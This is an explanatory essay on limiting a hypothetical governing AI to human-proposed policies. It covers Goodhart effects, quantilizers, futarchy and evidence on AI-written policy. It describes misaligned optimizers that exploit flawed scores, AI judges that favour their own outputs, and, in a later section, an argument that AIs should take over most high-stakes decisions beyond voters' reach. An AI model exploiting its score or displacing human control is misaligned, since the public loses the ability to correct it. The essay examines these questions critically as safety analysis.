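# Restricting a governing AI to choosing among human-proposed policies

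## What it means to restrict a governing AI to human proposals

A governing AI is an AI system with authority to decide which public policies take effect. No known government uses one, so arguments about how to limit one rest on theory, small experiments and the record of human institutions with similar rules.

One way to limit a governing AI is to bar it from inventing policies and let it choose only among those put forward by legislatures, political parties, expert bodies or citizens' assemblies. The menu is the set of policies the AI may choose from in a given decision. A proposer is a person or body with the right to put a policy on the menu, and the status quo is the policy that stays in force if the AI chooses nothing. The hope is that small errors in the AI's values will do less damage when every option came from people.

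### Why a nearly right score can select a bad policy

A governing AI needs to rank policies, and it will do so by a score, its own estimate of how good each policy is. Nobody can write down everything a society cares about, so the score will leave things out, including some harms. A modest error in the score usually causes a modest loss when the AI compares two or three ordinary policies. But when it searches a very wide set of options for the highest score, it also selects for the policies that the score most overrates.

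This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the idea to Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized.

A respected measure can differ greatly from what people want it to measure, as British unemployment figures did after the industrial job losses of the 1980s and early 1990s. Many former miners and steelworkers claimed incapacity benefits, so the count of people on unemployment benefits left them out. Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022), in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, report that the number of people out of work on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. Health alone could not explain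 the rise, since general health was slowly improving. *Changes in the profile of men claiming incapacity benefit* reports that men who lost their jobs in the coalfields mostly moved into "permanent sickness" and recorded unemployment did not rise to match. Times Higher Education reported in 1995 that fewer people in the coalfields were on the dole than ten years earlier. Official unemployment in pit villages was 10 to 15 percent, while Fothergill and Beatty thought the real rate among men could be 30 percent.

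It is disputed whether anyone arranged this on purpose. In Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, an opposition member alleged that the government pressured people to take sickness benefits to lower the unemployment figures, and the employment secretary denied it. Beatty and colleagues stress that the claims were not fraudulent. Intent hardly matters for a governing AI. If its score relied on recorded unemployment, a policy that moved workers onto sickness benefits would score about as well as one that found them jobs, and might be much easier to carry out. The evidence of deliberate gaming is firmer for a federal job-training program in the United States. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a loop in which the federal agency set performance measures, local managers learned to game them, and the agency rewrote the measures, possibly setting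 off new gaming.

Choosing by flawed estimates sometimes does very little harm. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when a decision maker ranks alternatives by estimates that contain errors. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, reproduces the paper's example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects a gain that does not exist. With 20 such options the average overestimate is about 1.87, and with a thousand it is about 3.24. The chooser's expectations become less accurate as the number of options grows, but the choice itself does no harm in this example because all the options are equally good.

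A single rare option can do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example from the training of language models. A model produces three possible answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score looks useful on the model's ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But the rare answer, which is the worst of the three, has the highest score. Drawing at random from the model's ordinary output gives an average quality of 0.743, while choosing the answer with the highest score gives 0.4.

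Under some conditions the loss has no limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and an optimizer whose goal includes only some of the things people value. The optimizer keeps shifting resources away from whatever the goal omits because it can use them to raise its score. If this process settles, the omitted things end up at their lowest possible level. In an example about content recommendation, the goal counts advertising revenue and quality of engagement but omits diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops. The loss is unlimited only if resource limits force real trade-offs and the omitted things can fall very far. Public policy often meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second, since courts, budgets and elections usually stop a decline somewhere.

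The effect of optimizing a score also depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose the score equals true value plus an error, both follow bell curves, and true value varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that raising the score then keeps raising true value, although the correlation between them falls to zero among the top-scoring options. If the error is unrelated to true value and has half its variance, each extra point of score adds about two thirds of a point of true value. They call this case benign. They also construct a case where extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve and large errors go with low true value, so raising the score pushes expected true value down toward its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar threshold, with optimization staying useful while extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, then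 becoming useless and eventually harmful as extreme errors become more common.

An imperfect score does not always lead to disaster, but it should not be trusted just because it has worked on small decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law that appear at roughly successive levels of optimization, so a system could pass every test at one level and fail at the next. From the lowest level to the highest, the forms involve chance errors, indicators that go along with the goal without causing it, options far outside the range where the score was accurate, and other agents who exploit the score.

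Restricting a governing AI to human proposals changes which policies it can choose, but not how it scores them. The restriction certainly leaves far fewer options, and it is meant to remove the strange ones whose scores would be most wrong. Whether human proposals are free of large hidden harms is an empirical question, and the British case gives some reason to doubt it, since people wrote those benefit rules.

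### The procedure in four steps

Dividing the restriction into four steps makes it easier to assess, because designers could get any one step wrong while getting the others right.

1. **Who may propose.** A rule names the proposers, and may also say how many policies each can submit and by when. The person who formally submits a proposal is its sponsor, whoever drafted it.
2. **What weight each proposal gets.** The weights add up to one. They could be equal, or follow seats in a legislature, or reflect how many separate groups arrived at much the same idea.
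3. **How the AI scores the proposals.** For each one the AI estimates how much better or worse things would go than under the status quo.
4. **How it picks.** A fixed rule turns the scores, and perhaps the weights, into one decision, which may be to keep the status quo.

In the strict version, the AI must accept or reject each proposal without changing it. The AI's values enter when it scores the proposals, so the worry about small errors in those values applies to that step. The other steps determine how much those errors matter.

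### Taking the top item and quantilizing

People often confuse two different rules for the last step. Under the simpler rule, the AI chooses the proposal with the highest score and ignores the weights, so a policy with one obscure sponsor counts for as much as one that half the legislature supports.

The alternative, called a quantilizer, uses chance. It starts from a base distribution, which is a reference set of options with a probability attached to each. It sorts the options by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks at random from that fraction according to the original probabilities. The size of the fraction, q, is measured by probability rather than by number of options. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the best-scoring options that together hold a tenth of the probability. A smaller q means stronger optimization.

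Jessica Taylor proposed this idea in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, in a paper for a workshop at a 2016 AI conference. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The resulting AI would behave like a compromise between a person and a maximizer, because the score steers it toward good outcomes and the human-like base distribution keeps it away from bizarre means. According to *Embedded Agency*, the appeal is that one can specify a safe class of actions without having to trust every action in it.

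In the language-model example with three answers, suppose the lottery uses a q of 0.5. The rare bad answer has the top score but fills only 0.02 of that 0.5, and the best answer fills the remaining 0.48. The average quality is 0.88, compared with 0.743 for a random draw and 0.4 for always picking the top score. The lottery still picks the bad answer 4 percent of the time, and it protects against that answer only because the answer was rare to begin with. Taylor's theorem generalizes this into a limit on expected hidden cost.

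The two rules become the same when the quantilizer's q is low enough. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that a quantilizer with q equal to 1 reproduces the base distribution, while one with q close to zero takes the best-scoring option that the distribution contains. On a menu of 20 equally weighted proposals, each holds 5 percent of the probability, so any q of 0.05 or less selects the top-scoring proposal. A government could therefore announce that it had adopted a quantilizer but set q so low that the AI always picks the top-scoring proposal.

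A short menu of proposals has a practical advantage over Taylor's general setting because nobody has to train a quantilizer. In a comment in Forethought's newsletter, one of the newsletter's authors calls how to train one an open problem. With a menu, the AI can score the proposals, and ordinary software or a public lottery can make the draw.

Applying this to the policy of a whole society extends Taylor's idea, which concerned actions a human would be likely to take. A policy proposal is something a person wants a government to do, often to other people's disadvantage, and the person may have written it to get it chosen. Governments also make decisions repeatedly, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The arithmetic still works for a menu of proposals, but the reasons for thinking the base distribution is safe may not apply.

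### A region that loses its main employers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules differ. Several large employers in one region close within a few months. Proposers submit 20 policies, each with a weight of 5 percent. The AI scores every policy against the status quo, which counts as zero. Each policy's true value, which nobody can see at the time, is its score minus any hidden harm.

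| Proposal | AI score | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move older laid-off workers onto a health-related benefit | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Subsidize wages at firms that hire laid-off workers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Retrain workers at local colleges | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hire workers to repair roads and public buildings | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pay moving costs for families who find work elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 50 |
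| The other fifteen, on average (all score below 50) | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The top proposal scores well because recorded unemployment falls at once. Its hidden harm is that people who could have worked spend years without a job. Choosing it therefore leaves the region slightly worse off than doing nothing. A quantilizer with q at 0.25 draws from the top five proposals, and its choice has an average true value of 50. With q at 0.1, it draws from the top two and averages 35, the same as picking any of the 20 at random.

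These results depend on which proposal has the hidden cost. If it were one near the bottom of the list, taking the top proposal would yield 90, while the quantilizer with q at 0.25 would average only 70. Choosing by lottery gives some protection against a hidden cost in the top proposal, but it can also pass over good policies.

The menu can also exclude good policies. Suppose a free search by the AI would find a policy with a score of 200 that no proposer had thought of. The score would be the same whether the policy's true value was 200 or it carried a hidden harm of 1,000. If its true value is 200, the menu has a coverage gap, meaning a good policy (or a whole kind of policy) that nobody has proposed.

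### Three views of the restriction

Supporters regard the restriction as a valuable safeguard. They expect human proposals to stay fairly close to what people understand and have tried before, which leaves the AI fewer extreme options to choose by mistake if its scoring is wrong.

Critics who want the AI to be able to choose AI-written policies too think the restriction gives up too much. They can draw on *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which does not discuss this rule but argues that AI far beyond human ability could bring gains so large that it is especially important not to waste them.

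Others object that the restriction gives power to whoever writes the proposals. A proposer who controls which alternatives to the status quo the AI considers, known as an agenda setter, may determine much of the outcome.

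## The case for choosing only among human proposals

Four arguments support the restriction. Two are reasons to think that human proposals give the AI better options to choose from, and the other two are reasons to think that the restriction keeps people in charge of their own government. Some practical experience also comes from organizations that let people submit proposals and use betting markets to choose among them.

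### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People who draft policy know things they would never think to write down, such as which offices could carry out a new rule and which groups would resist it. They drop unworkable ideas before submitting anything. Their proposals therefore reflect some of this knowledge even if the AI's score doesn't account for it, and bizarre options should be rare.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defense of this kind of knowledge in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagines an official who must set policy on inflation. The official could rank every value at stake, list every possible policy (including the abolition of all prices and markets), and work out which one serves the values best. Or the official could try to keep prices level, weigh that against a few other goals such as full employment, and ignore most other values for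 the time being. Lindblom thought real officials work in the second way. As Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains, they usually consider only policies that differ a little from the ones in force. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* adds that officials know the history of past policies intimately, so they and outsiders can baffle each other even when both are talking sensibly.

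Small policy changes would help if the AI's way of scoring policies is flawed. A policy close to the status quo resembles policies whose results are known, so the AI can use evidence to estimate its effects. If the estimate is wrong, people have a fair chance of noticing and reversing the policy.

But Lindblom's case supports small steps more than it supports human authorship. People can propose drastic changes, such as abolishing a currency, and an AI could be required to propose only small ones. His case also relied on the limits of human analysis, which a capable AI may not share. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's approach has disappeared as a distinct method, but that its main components flourish in fields such as computer science. These components are searching close to the current solution, adapting repeatedly, and spreading the thinking over many minds. Software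 can do the first two. The third, which Lindblom emphasized, is a better reason to involve people. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that the political system often takes fuller account of a society's values than any attempt to analyze them all. A menu of policies could have that advantage if many rival groups wrote it, but not if a single ministry did.

People with inside knowledge can also use it for their own benefit. An official who knows how the state counts the unemployed, for example, knows how to lower the count without reducing unemployment. Even if bad proposals are rare, an AI that always picks the highest-scoring proposal will still pick the bad one it overrates.

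### Where a quantilizer's options come from

In an online discussion of quantilizers, one participant asked where a base distribution of likely human actions could come from. A very good model of a person would put nearly all the probability on the action that person will take. A worse model would spread the probability over more actions, but the spread would reflect the model's errors more than anything about the person.

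Suppose the model gives a 99 percent chance that an official will choose plan X, and the quantilizer uses a q of 0.1. Even if X has the lowest score of all, the other plans make up only 0.01 of the 0.1 probability that the quantilizer samples from, and X makes up the remaining 0.09. The quantilizer therefore picks X nine times out of ten, which is little different from letting the official decide.

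The person could deliberately choose at random, but the questioner did not see how anyone would do that. One participant replied that people pass over many plans because the plans never occurred to them, not because they judged them bad, so one could vary the circumstances and see how the prediction changes. For example, the model might list the choices in a different order, or assume that the person felt slightly colder or had just thought of a random word. The same participant conceded that this can go wrong, since feeling colder is a poor reason to change one's mind about a jacket if the weather has not changed. Someone else suggested leaving humans out and weighting each action by how little it would disturb the agent's ability to achieve various goals. This needs no model of a person, but it gives up the link to human judgment.

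A menu of human proposals avoids the puzzle because nobody has to model anyone. Twenty proposals from 20 proposers offer a real range of options, produced by people who disagree. This is the most technical of the four arguments, and it seems to deserve more attention than it gets.

This argument has two weak points. First, the weights on the proposed policies come from a rule that somebody chose, not from facts about how likely a person is to do something. If the rule weights all proposals equally, a party that splits one idea into five near-copies gets five times the weight. Second, proposers write policies to get them chosen, and the forum discussion did not address the mathematical question of whether the limit on expected hidden harm still holds when they do.

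### Someone who can answer for the policy

If every option comes from people, every policy in force has a human author whom the public can question and punish. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an institution does, a forum can make it justify itself, and someone can impose consequences. Central banks have all three, since they publish minutes, testify before legislators and have leaders whom politicians can replace. A bank can be weak on one and still strong on the others, but Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would weaken all three together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves.

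Restricting the AI to human proposals restores some accountability. The person who proposed a policy can explain it in terms a legislature understands, and voters can remove a proposer who holds office. But the proposer may not know why the AI preferred that policy to the alternatives, and can truthfully say the AI chose it if it fails. Today, a cabinet usually both proposes a policy and pushes it through, so voters know whom to blame.

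*State v. Loomis* (2016), a court case that Rost discusses, shows the difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and allowed it to inform a sentence but not determine it, so the final decision stayed with a judge who could answer for it. Under the menu rule, people write the proposals and the AI makes the final choice, so the rule secures accountability for what policies contain but much less for why one of them became law. Publishing the AI's scores and reasons would help only as far as people could check them.

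### A share of self-government

When an AI can choose only among human proposals, people still decide which policies are considered. They lose that control if the AI devises the policies itself, and this is a loss even if the policies are good.

Rost's paper is a hard test for this argument. Rost considers an AI far more capable than any human institution, but with authority only in a limited field, under a constitution that lets people override it and requires them to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. The arrangement still fails four of six tests for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix two of those failures, the pressure to keep widening the AI's field and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new theory.

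The legitimacy problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens must be able to assess the reasons behind the power that rules them. They cannot do this if no human can understand the reasoning. Non-domination is the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard of freedom, under which even a kind ruler dominates people who cannot control the ruler's power to interfere with them.

Rost does not consider limiting the AI to a menu of human proposals, which would have mixed results. Citizens could read each policy and its author's reasons, though perhaps not follow why the AI preferred it. Proposals from a citizens' assembly would also partly meet a requirement that Rost takes from Jürgen Habermas, that law grow out of discussion among free and equal citizens. The menu would help guard against domination too, because the AI could not impose a policy that nobody had proposed. Rost suggests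 that structural limits strong enough to hold at any level of capability might one day guard against domination as public contestation does now, and a menu enforced by ordinary software could be such a limit.

How much protection this restriction gives depends on how much the proposals differ. An AI choosing between abolishing a pension system and doubling it has enormous power, while an AI choosing among three similar pension formulas has very little power but also contributes very little. The restriction also doesn't stop the AI's authority from growing, because humans can propose letting it decide more. Rost describes legislatures handing over one area after another because the AI does well, with each step properly authorized.

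Rost argues that tests drawn from democratic theory give varied results for existing institutions, in reply to the possible objection that they are bound to fail an AI defined as incomprehensible. Still, the verdict is about an AI far more capable than its overseers. If the AI were only somewhat better than them, they could check many of its choices, and the menu would make that easier by keeping the options few and readable.

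### Futarchy, a working relative

Futarchy similarly separates proposing policies from choosing among them, but a betting market makes the choice instead of an AI. The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in a short manifesto, *Futarchy* (2000), and at greater length in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007).

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation after the fact.
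2. Someone submits a proposal.
3. Two markets open. In both, traders buy and sell an asset that pays more if measured welfare turns out higher. Trades in one market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails.
4. If the price in the "pass" market is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law.
5. Traders in the other market get their money back. The official welfare figure later settles the bets that remain.

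If the asset trades at 104 in the "pass" market and 100 in the "fail" market, traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the policy. Anyone who thinks 104 is too high can sell, and will profit if the policy passes and measured welfare turns out lower. Hanson points out in *Futarchy* that racetrack odds beat racetrack experts and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. The market price corresponds to the AI's score. Like that score, it leaves out anything the welfare measure omits, because traders have no reason to care about it.

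Hanson's 2007 paper limits proposals to those that pass qualification tests and follow an agenda process. His later blog post, *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem*, deals with proposers who slip in favors for themselves. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the country, and its sponsor adds a clause that gives the sponsor 8 and takes 9 from everyone else. The package is still worth 9, so it passes. Hanson would auction the right to submit the next bill and, if some version of it passes, pay the winner a share of the gain that the market estimates. During a short pause, others could pay a set fee to propose versions with different transfers. A version without the sponsor's clause would be worth 10 and would win. A reader of the blog objected that amendments often add favors to ordinary bills, and an auction clearly helps people with money. If a governing AI has to choose from a menu of take-it-or-leave-it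 packages, proposers can use their good ideas to get favors for themselves.

### What the trials found

No country has adopted futarchy. Its trials have been in cryptocurrency, mostly in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that pool money and run partly on software rules.

Optimism, which oversees a family of linked blockchains, compared futarchy with its own grants council in 2025. Each method picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens, with the aim of increasing the value of the assets that users deposit on those blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters traded with play money, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Two of the five picks were the same. Over 84 days, deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's. One project accounted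 for most of the difference, and the council had ranked it sixth, one point short of the top five. The market's picks included the two best performers and the worst one. Its forecasts were far too high. By one commenter's count, the market predicted growth of about $239 million for its five picks, and they grew by about $31 million.

Members of the council disputed the comparison. One wrote that they had received little more than a list of names, and that a random selection would have been a better control. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications as usual. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* adds that picking projects that grow is different from making them grow, so even a clear win would not prove that the grants helped. With three differing picks on each side, the trial mainly suggests that the market did no worse than a committee working with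 little information.

MetaDAO, a group on the Solana blockchain, goes further by letting markets make binding decisions. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight projects launched under its system by the end of 2025, up from two a quarter earlier. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 to $3.6 million. But MetaDAO's revenue fell by close to 80 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. Some of the market decisions have been unwelcome. One rejected a discounted $6 million token sale to investors, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. Another shut down mtnCapital, an investment fund that had raised about $5.7 million five months earlier, according to Blockworks' *Umbra's ICO and MetaDAO's 'Unruggable' futarchy take center stage*.

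The most severe test came on July 31, 2026, when someone proposed that Umbra, a privacy project under MetaDAO's system, send its entire treasury of about $1.57 million to the proposer's own wallet. According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker spent about $135,000 pushing the "pass" price up and the "fail" price down. Other traders profited by taking the opposite side, and the proposal failed with the "pass" price 17 percent below the "fail" price. A month earlier, an attacker had bought about $4.4 million of tokens in BonkDAO, which decides by vote, used them to approve a similar proposal, and left with an estimated $20 million.

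The market's defense in the Umbra case is encouraging, but a person wrote that proposal, and it was plain theft, so human authorship alone does not keep dangerous options out. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that open submission needs trusted human reviewers, and Blockworks notes that MetaDAO itself has six key holders, any three of whom can remove or cancel a proposal. The Umbra defense also depended on strangers who earned money by correcting a wrong price. An AI with a single score has no such traders, so a government would have to reward people for finding its mistakes.

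Other features of these trials make their results hard to apply to a state. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) judges that markets suit MetaDAO because its main goal is to raise the value of its token, but calls it debatable whether they suit every kind of governance. Citizens have nothing like a token, which has a price every minute and which unhappy holders can sell.

### Whether the prices measure a policy's effect

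The main objection to futarchy is that its prices reflect what tends to accompany a policy, while a government needs to know what the policy would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the point in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates it with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organizers flip only the coin with the higher price, and buyers of the other contract get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B because they may learn which kind of coin it is before the organizers choose. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get the refund, whereas if it always lands heads, they collect the $1.

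This can lead to the wrong decision if the flip might happen before the truth comes out. Suppose each is equally likely to come first, and let p be the chance that B always lands heads. A buyer at price U gains p − U on average if the flip comes first, and p(1 − U) if the truth does, so the buyer breaks even when U = 2p/(1 + p). If p is 0.59, that price is about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A. Even if p were 0.45, B would cost about 62 cents and still beat A.

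In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in such cases but thinks organizers can avoid those cases. The bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. Hanson would announce the moment of decision just beforehand, offer "wait" as an option whenever the timing is uncertain, and let insiders trade.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that the problem remains even when the market has full control. Its example is a proposed half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market approves such waste only when the economy is strong, the "pass" price will reflect a strong economy and the market will approve the statue, even though it does slight harm. Deciding a few cases by coin flip barely helps, because randomizing 5 percent of decisions removes only 5 percent of the false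 association. The essay's real-world evidence is thin. In markets at Ford on possible car features, traders were too optimistic about the low-priced ones, but Ford may have canceled some of those bets, which would explain the result equally well.

A governing AI would not automatically inherit this flaw, since nobody refunds its bets and it can try to estimate effects directly. But it could still learn the same confusion from its data. Governments tend to pass emergency stimulus when a crisis is coming, so an AI that learned from past policies might conclude that stimulus causes crises and reject a good human proposal for it.

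## The case for letting the AI write options too

A governing AI that can only choose among human-proposed policies can do no better than the best of them. If all 20 plans for a region that has lost its employers are mediocre, even an AI with perfect judgment will pick a mediocre one. Critics see this limit as the restriction's main drawback, because the best policies may be ones that no person would think of.

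Quantilizers have the same problem. Drawing from the best 1 percent of what people ordinarily do works well for tasks that people sometimes do well. But no ordinary research plan has cured most cancers, so a plan from the best 1 percent of ordinary plans probably won't either. An AI could string together a hundred ordinary steps, but the whole sequence might be something no person would ever do, so the reasons for trusting ordinary human actions would not apply to it.

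It is less clear how much of public policy resembles cancer research. Governments often know of a good policy but lack the votes or money to enact it, and having more options would not help with that. New ideas matter more where nobody knows what would work, or where society changes faster than people can draft proposals.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog would give AI far more than the right to add options. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, he argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and should be willing to change their values through moral reasoning. He expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

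The argument applies to human-written menus because people's moral blind spots limit what they propose. Past societies did terrible things that their members thought normal, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that ours is the first exception. For example, wild animals make up almost all sentient beings, but most people have never considered whether their suffering matters, so few would propose a policy about it. An AI adviser could point this out, but Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't care much. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without this kind of moral guidance would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best possible one.

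This case applies to a future AI that meets demanding conditions. Bentham's Bulldog wants there to be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. It must also be skilled at philosophy, change its preferences only for good reasons, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. According to the essay, today's AIs fail at least the condition on preferences. Choosing among human-proposed policies could be one test of whether an AI meets these conditions.

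Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about self-government by arguing that representative democracy already hands decisions to others, and that people could keep the solar system while AIs direct resources farther away. The comparison with elections is weak, because voters can remove their representatives. In one version the essay favors, AIs gain political rights and become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions, so people could not vote them out. People would also struggle to tell the AI's best policy from one based on a mistake if the best policy rests on a moral insight they cannot appreciate.

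*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* recommends AI advice for leaders and AI-assisted audits of their conduct, but its author does not want AI to replace top executives anytime soon. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) suggests using AI to help generate and evaluate options and to summarize large numbers of public comments. Neither proposal needs a governing AI, so a person can support AI-written options without wanting AI to make the decisions.

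### How AI-written options compare with human ones

The best-known comparison involves the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements of common ground for small groups. It works as follows.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winners from those predictions.
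4. Members rank the leading statements and criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write revised ones.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared statements written by an AI with statements written by human mediators in 75 groups of six people. One randomly chosen member of each group received training as a mediator and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but no fairer as summaries. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the AI would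 beat a professional.

According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. Much of the gain therefore came from writing many drafts and predicting well which one people would approve. That supports the critics' hope for a wide search, but real group members judged the winning statement within minutes, whereas a government may wait years to learn whether a policy was good.

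Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, come closer to actual policy. They took 10 papers from a Chinese social security journal, removed the policy recommendations, and had two AI models write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts ranked the human and AI versions without knowing who wrote which. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came first on nine of the 10 papers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came last on nine. On social insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 supplied contribution rates, fines and a timetable, while the human authors mostly gave principles. The human version came first on the paper about support for disabled older people, for which the human authors designed policy around whole families.

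DeepSeek-R1's lead may partly come from how the study presented the human recommendations. Ke and colleagues condensed them into bullet points to make all the versions look alike, using DeepSeek-R1 for the first conversion. Other experts checked that the meaning survived, but the human versions may still have lost detail, and detail was DeepSeek-R1's main advantage on the delivery riders. The experts who judged the recommendations also saw only the written proposals, not their results.

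Ideas that look good on paper can work less well in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas for language-technology research, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and reviewers judged the results without knowing whether the idea came from a human or the AI. Before the projects began, reviewers had rated the AI's ideas higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.0 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. Afterward, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. With each idea counted once, that final difference was not statistically significant, but the drop in the AI's scores was significantly larger than the change in the human scores.

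A governing AI that made the same error would misjudge policies depending on who wrote them. If it had relied on the early ratings, it would have favored the AI ideas and probably gained nothing. Those ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, and newer models' ideas may hold up better in practice. But a governing AI would still have to score policies before anyone carried them out, and the reviewers made their mistakes at that stage.

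AI judges may be biased toward proposals that AI helped write. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares 36 proposals by people working with AI and 34 by people working with each other. GPT-4.1 gave 42 percent of the AI-assisted proposals an average score of at least 4, compared with 24 percent of the others. When a human panel did the scoring, the shares were 17 and 18 percent. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) reports that AI judges based on GPT-4 and Cohere's models scored their own recommendations higher. An AI that both writes and scores policies could therefore favor its own without planning to.

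### What a wider search is worth

A wide search can be worthwhile even if the AI's scores are flawed. Suppose, for example, that the true values of possible policies follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the AI scores each policy at its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. On average, half of any high score is then true value and half is error.

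Let m be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages √2 × m, and the policy that earns it has an average true value of half that, or m/√2. With 20 options, m is 1.87 and the chosen policy has an average true value of about 1.3. With 10,000 options, m is 3.85 and the average true value is about 2.7. In both cases the AI's score for the chosen policy is on average twice the policy's true value, but the public still gets a policy about twice as good when the AI chooses from 10,000 options instead of 20.

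In this example, a wide search with a flawed score also beats a short menu with perfect judgment. An AI that scored 20 options without error would get 1.87, compared with 2.7 for the flawed search of 10,000. A wide search is also safer when the score is flawed, because the chance that the chosen policy is worse than the average option is exactly 1 in n + 1, where n is the number of options. That is 1 in 21 for 20 options and 1 in 10,001 for 10,000.

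Real scores could be much noisier. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) tests how well AI models match Chileans' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, and a simple prediction from each proposal's popularity scored higher. Matching people's preferences is a different task from judging whether a policy would work, but the result suggests ordinary errors could be large. They would shrink the benefit of a wide search but not reverse it. If the errors were three times as spread out as the true values, the best-scoring of 20 options would be worth 0.59 and the best-scoring of 10,000 would be worth 1.22.

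The calculation assumes that people and the AI draw their options from the same pool. If human proposals were on average 1.4 points better than the AI's, a menu of 20 human proposals would do as well as a menu of 10,000 AI-written ones. A gap that large is plausible if people drop most bad ideas before proposing them.

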